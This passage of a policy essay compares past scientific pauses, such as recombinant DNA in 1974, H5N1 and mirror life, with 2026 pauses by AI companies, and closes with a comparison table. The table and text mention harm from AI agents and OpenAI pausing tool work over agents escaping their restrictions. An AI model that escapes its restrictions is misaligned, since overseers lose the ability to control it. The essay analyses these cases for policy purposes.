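These pauses show that AI companies can stop expensive work at short notice. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for a risk nobody can quantify, because the companies were responding to failures that had already happened, whereas the biologists in 1974 stopped work without an accident to prompt them.

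Amodei wanted a slowdown that didn't depend on each company's reaction to its latest incident. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, which a company can take alone. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The November call for binding limits went further than the essay, but the companies still needed governments to act on it.

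### Conditions that made restraint easier

Restraint was easier when few people could do the work. The biologists who could make recombinant DNA in 1974 knew one another, and many relied on the same funder. Few countries had laboratories doing H5N1 transmission experiments, and nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. Frontier AI partly meets this condition, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. But those companies compete with one another, some are in rival countries, and no single funder could cut them all off. Having few developers isn't enough by itself, since there were even fewer leading developers in 2023 and they didn't pause.

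How much people would lose by stopping also matters. In 1975, recombinant DNA had no practical applications yet, so a pause delayed discoveries but didn't take a product away from anyone. The 2014 funding pause may have affected only about 18 NIH projects. A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little for now if research on mirror molecules continued. Stopping frontier AI development would sacrifice more, because companies already earn a lot from it and expect the next system to earn more. A short delay to one training run is much cheaper for them than an indefinite halt, which may be why they have accepted short delays.

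In the biological cases, researchers usually had alternatives, such as using weakened bacteria or making mirror molecules without making mirror cells. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the money for risky influenza experiments could instead pay for surveillance, vaccines and safer kinds of virology. They thought the experiments should be judged by how much they added to what the same money could achieve elsewhere. AI developers have partial substitutes in existing models and narrower systems, but these wouldn't satisfy a company that wants the most capable general-purpose system.

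A pause was probably easier to accept when people could check whether the condition for ending it had been met. The 1974 signatories asked for a conference within months, and anyone could tell whether it had taken place. The 2014 pause was to end when officials adopted a policy, which was just as easy to check but did not show whether the research was safe. A pause in frontier AI development could have a checkable end condition if developers and governments agreed beforehand on which tests and safeguards to require. So far, the companies have mostly decided for themselves when to resume.

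The cases are few, and the conditions tended to occur together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. AI partly meets the first and third conditions, meets little of the second, and could come to meet the fourth. Even with a checkable exit, a pause is less useful if it can end before anyone has learned much about the danger.

| Case | Feared harm | Probability known at the time | Who stopped what | Exit condition | Outcome |
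|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | new infectious or cancer-causing bacteria | no | scientists deferred two types of experiment | better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | most work resumed under graded rules, later relaxed |
| H5N1, 2012 | pandemic from an accident or misuse | no independent assessment | scientists halted transmission experiments | time for explanation and policy review | planned for 60 days; lasted a year |
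| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014 | pandemic from an accident or misuse | disputed estimates | US government withheld new funding | adoption of a new policy | lifted after three years, with case-by-case review |
| Mirror life, 2024 | lethal infections and ecological damage | no | scientists called for nobody to make mirror organisms | compelling evidence of safety | support for a moratorium; dispute over earlier steps |
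| AI open letter, 2023 | harms up to loss of control | no figure given | no leading company | at least six months, with shared safety rules | no general pause |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | further harm from AI agents | no agreed estimate | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | company's own judgement | largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | further harm from AI agents | no agreed estimate | Anthropic paused hacking evaluations and riskier training | company's own judgement | riskier training paused for several weeks |
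| OpenAI, September 2026 | agents escaping their restrictions | no agreed estimate | OpenAI paused work with tools on its most capable models | company's confidence in additional safeguards | no end date announced with the pause |
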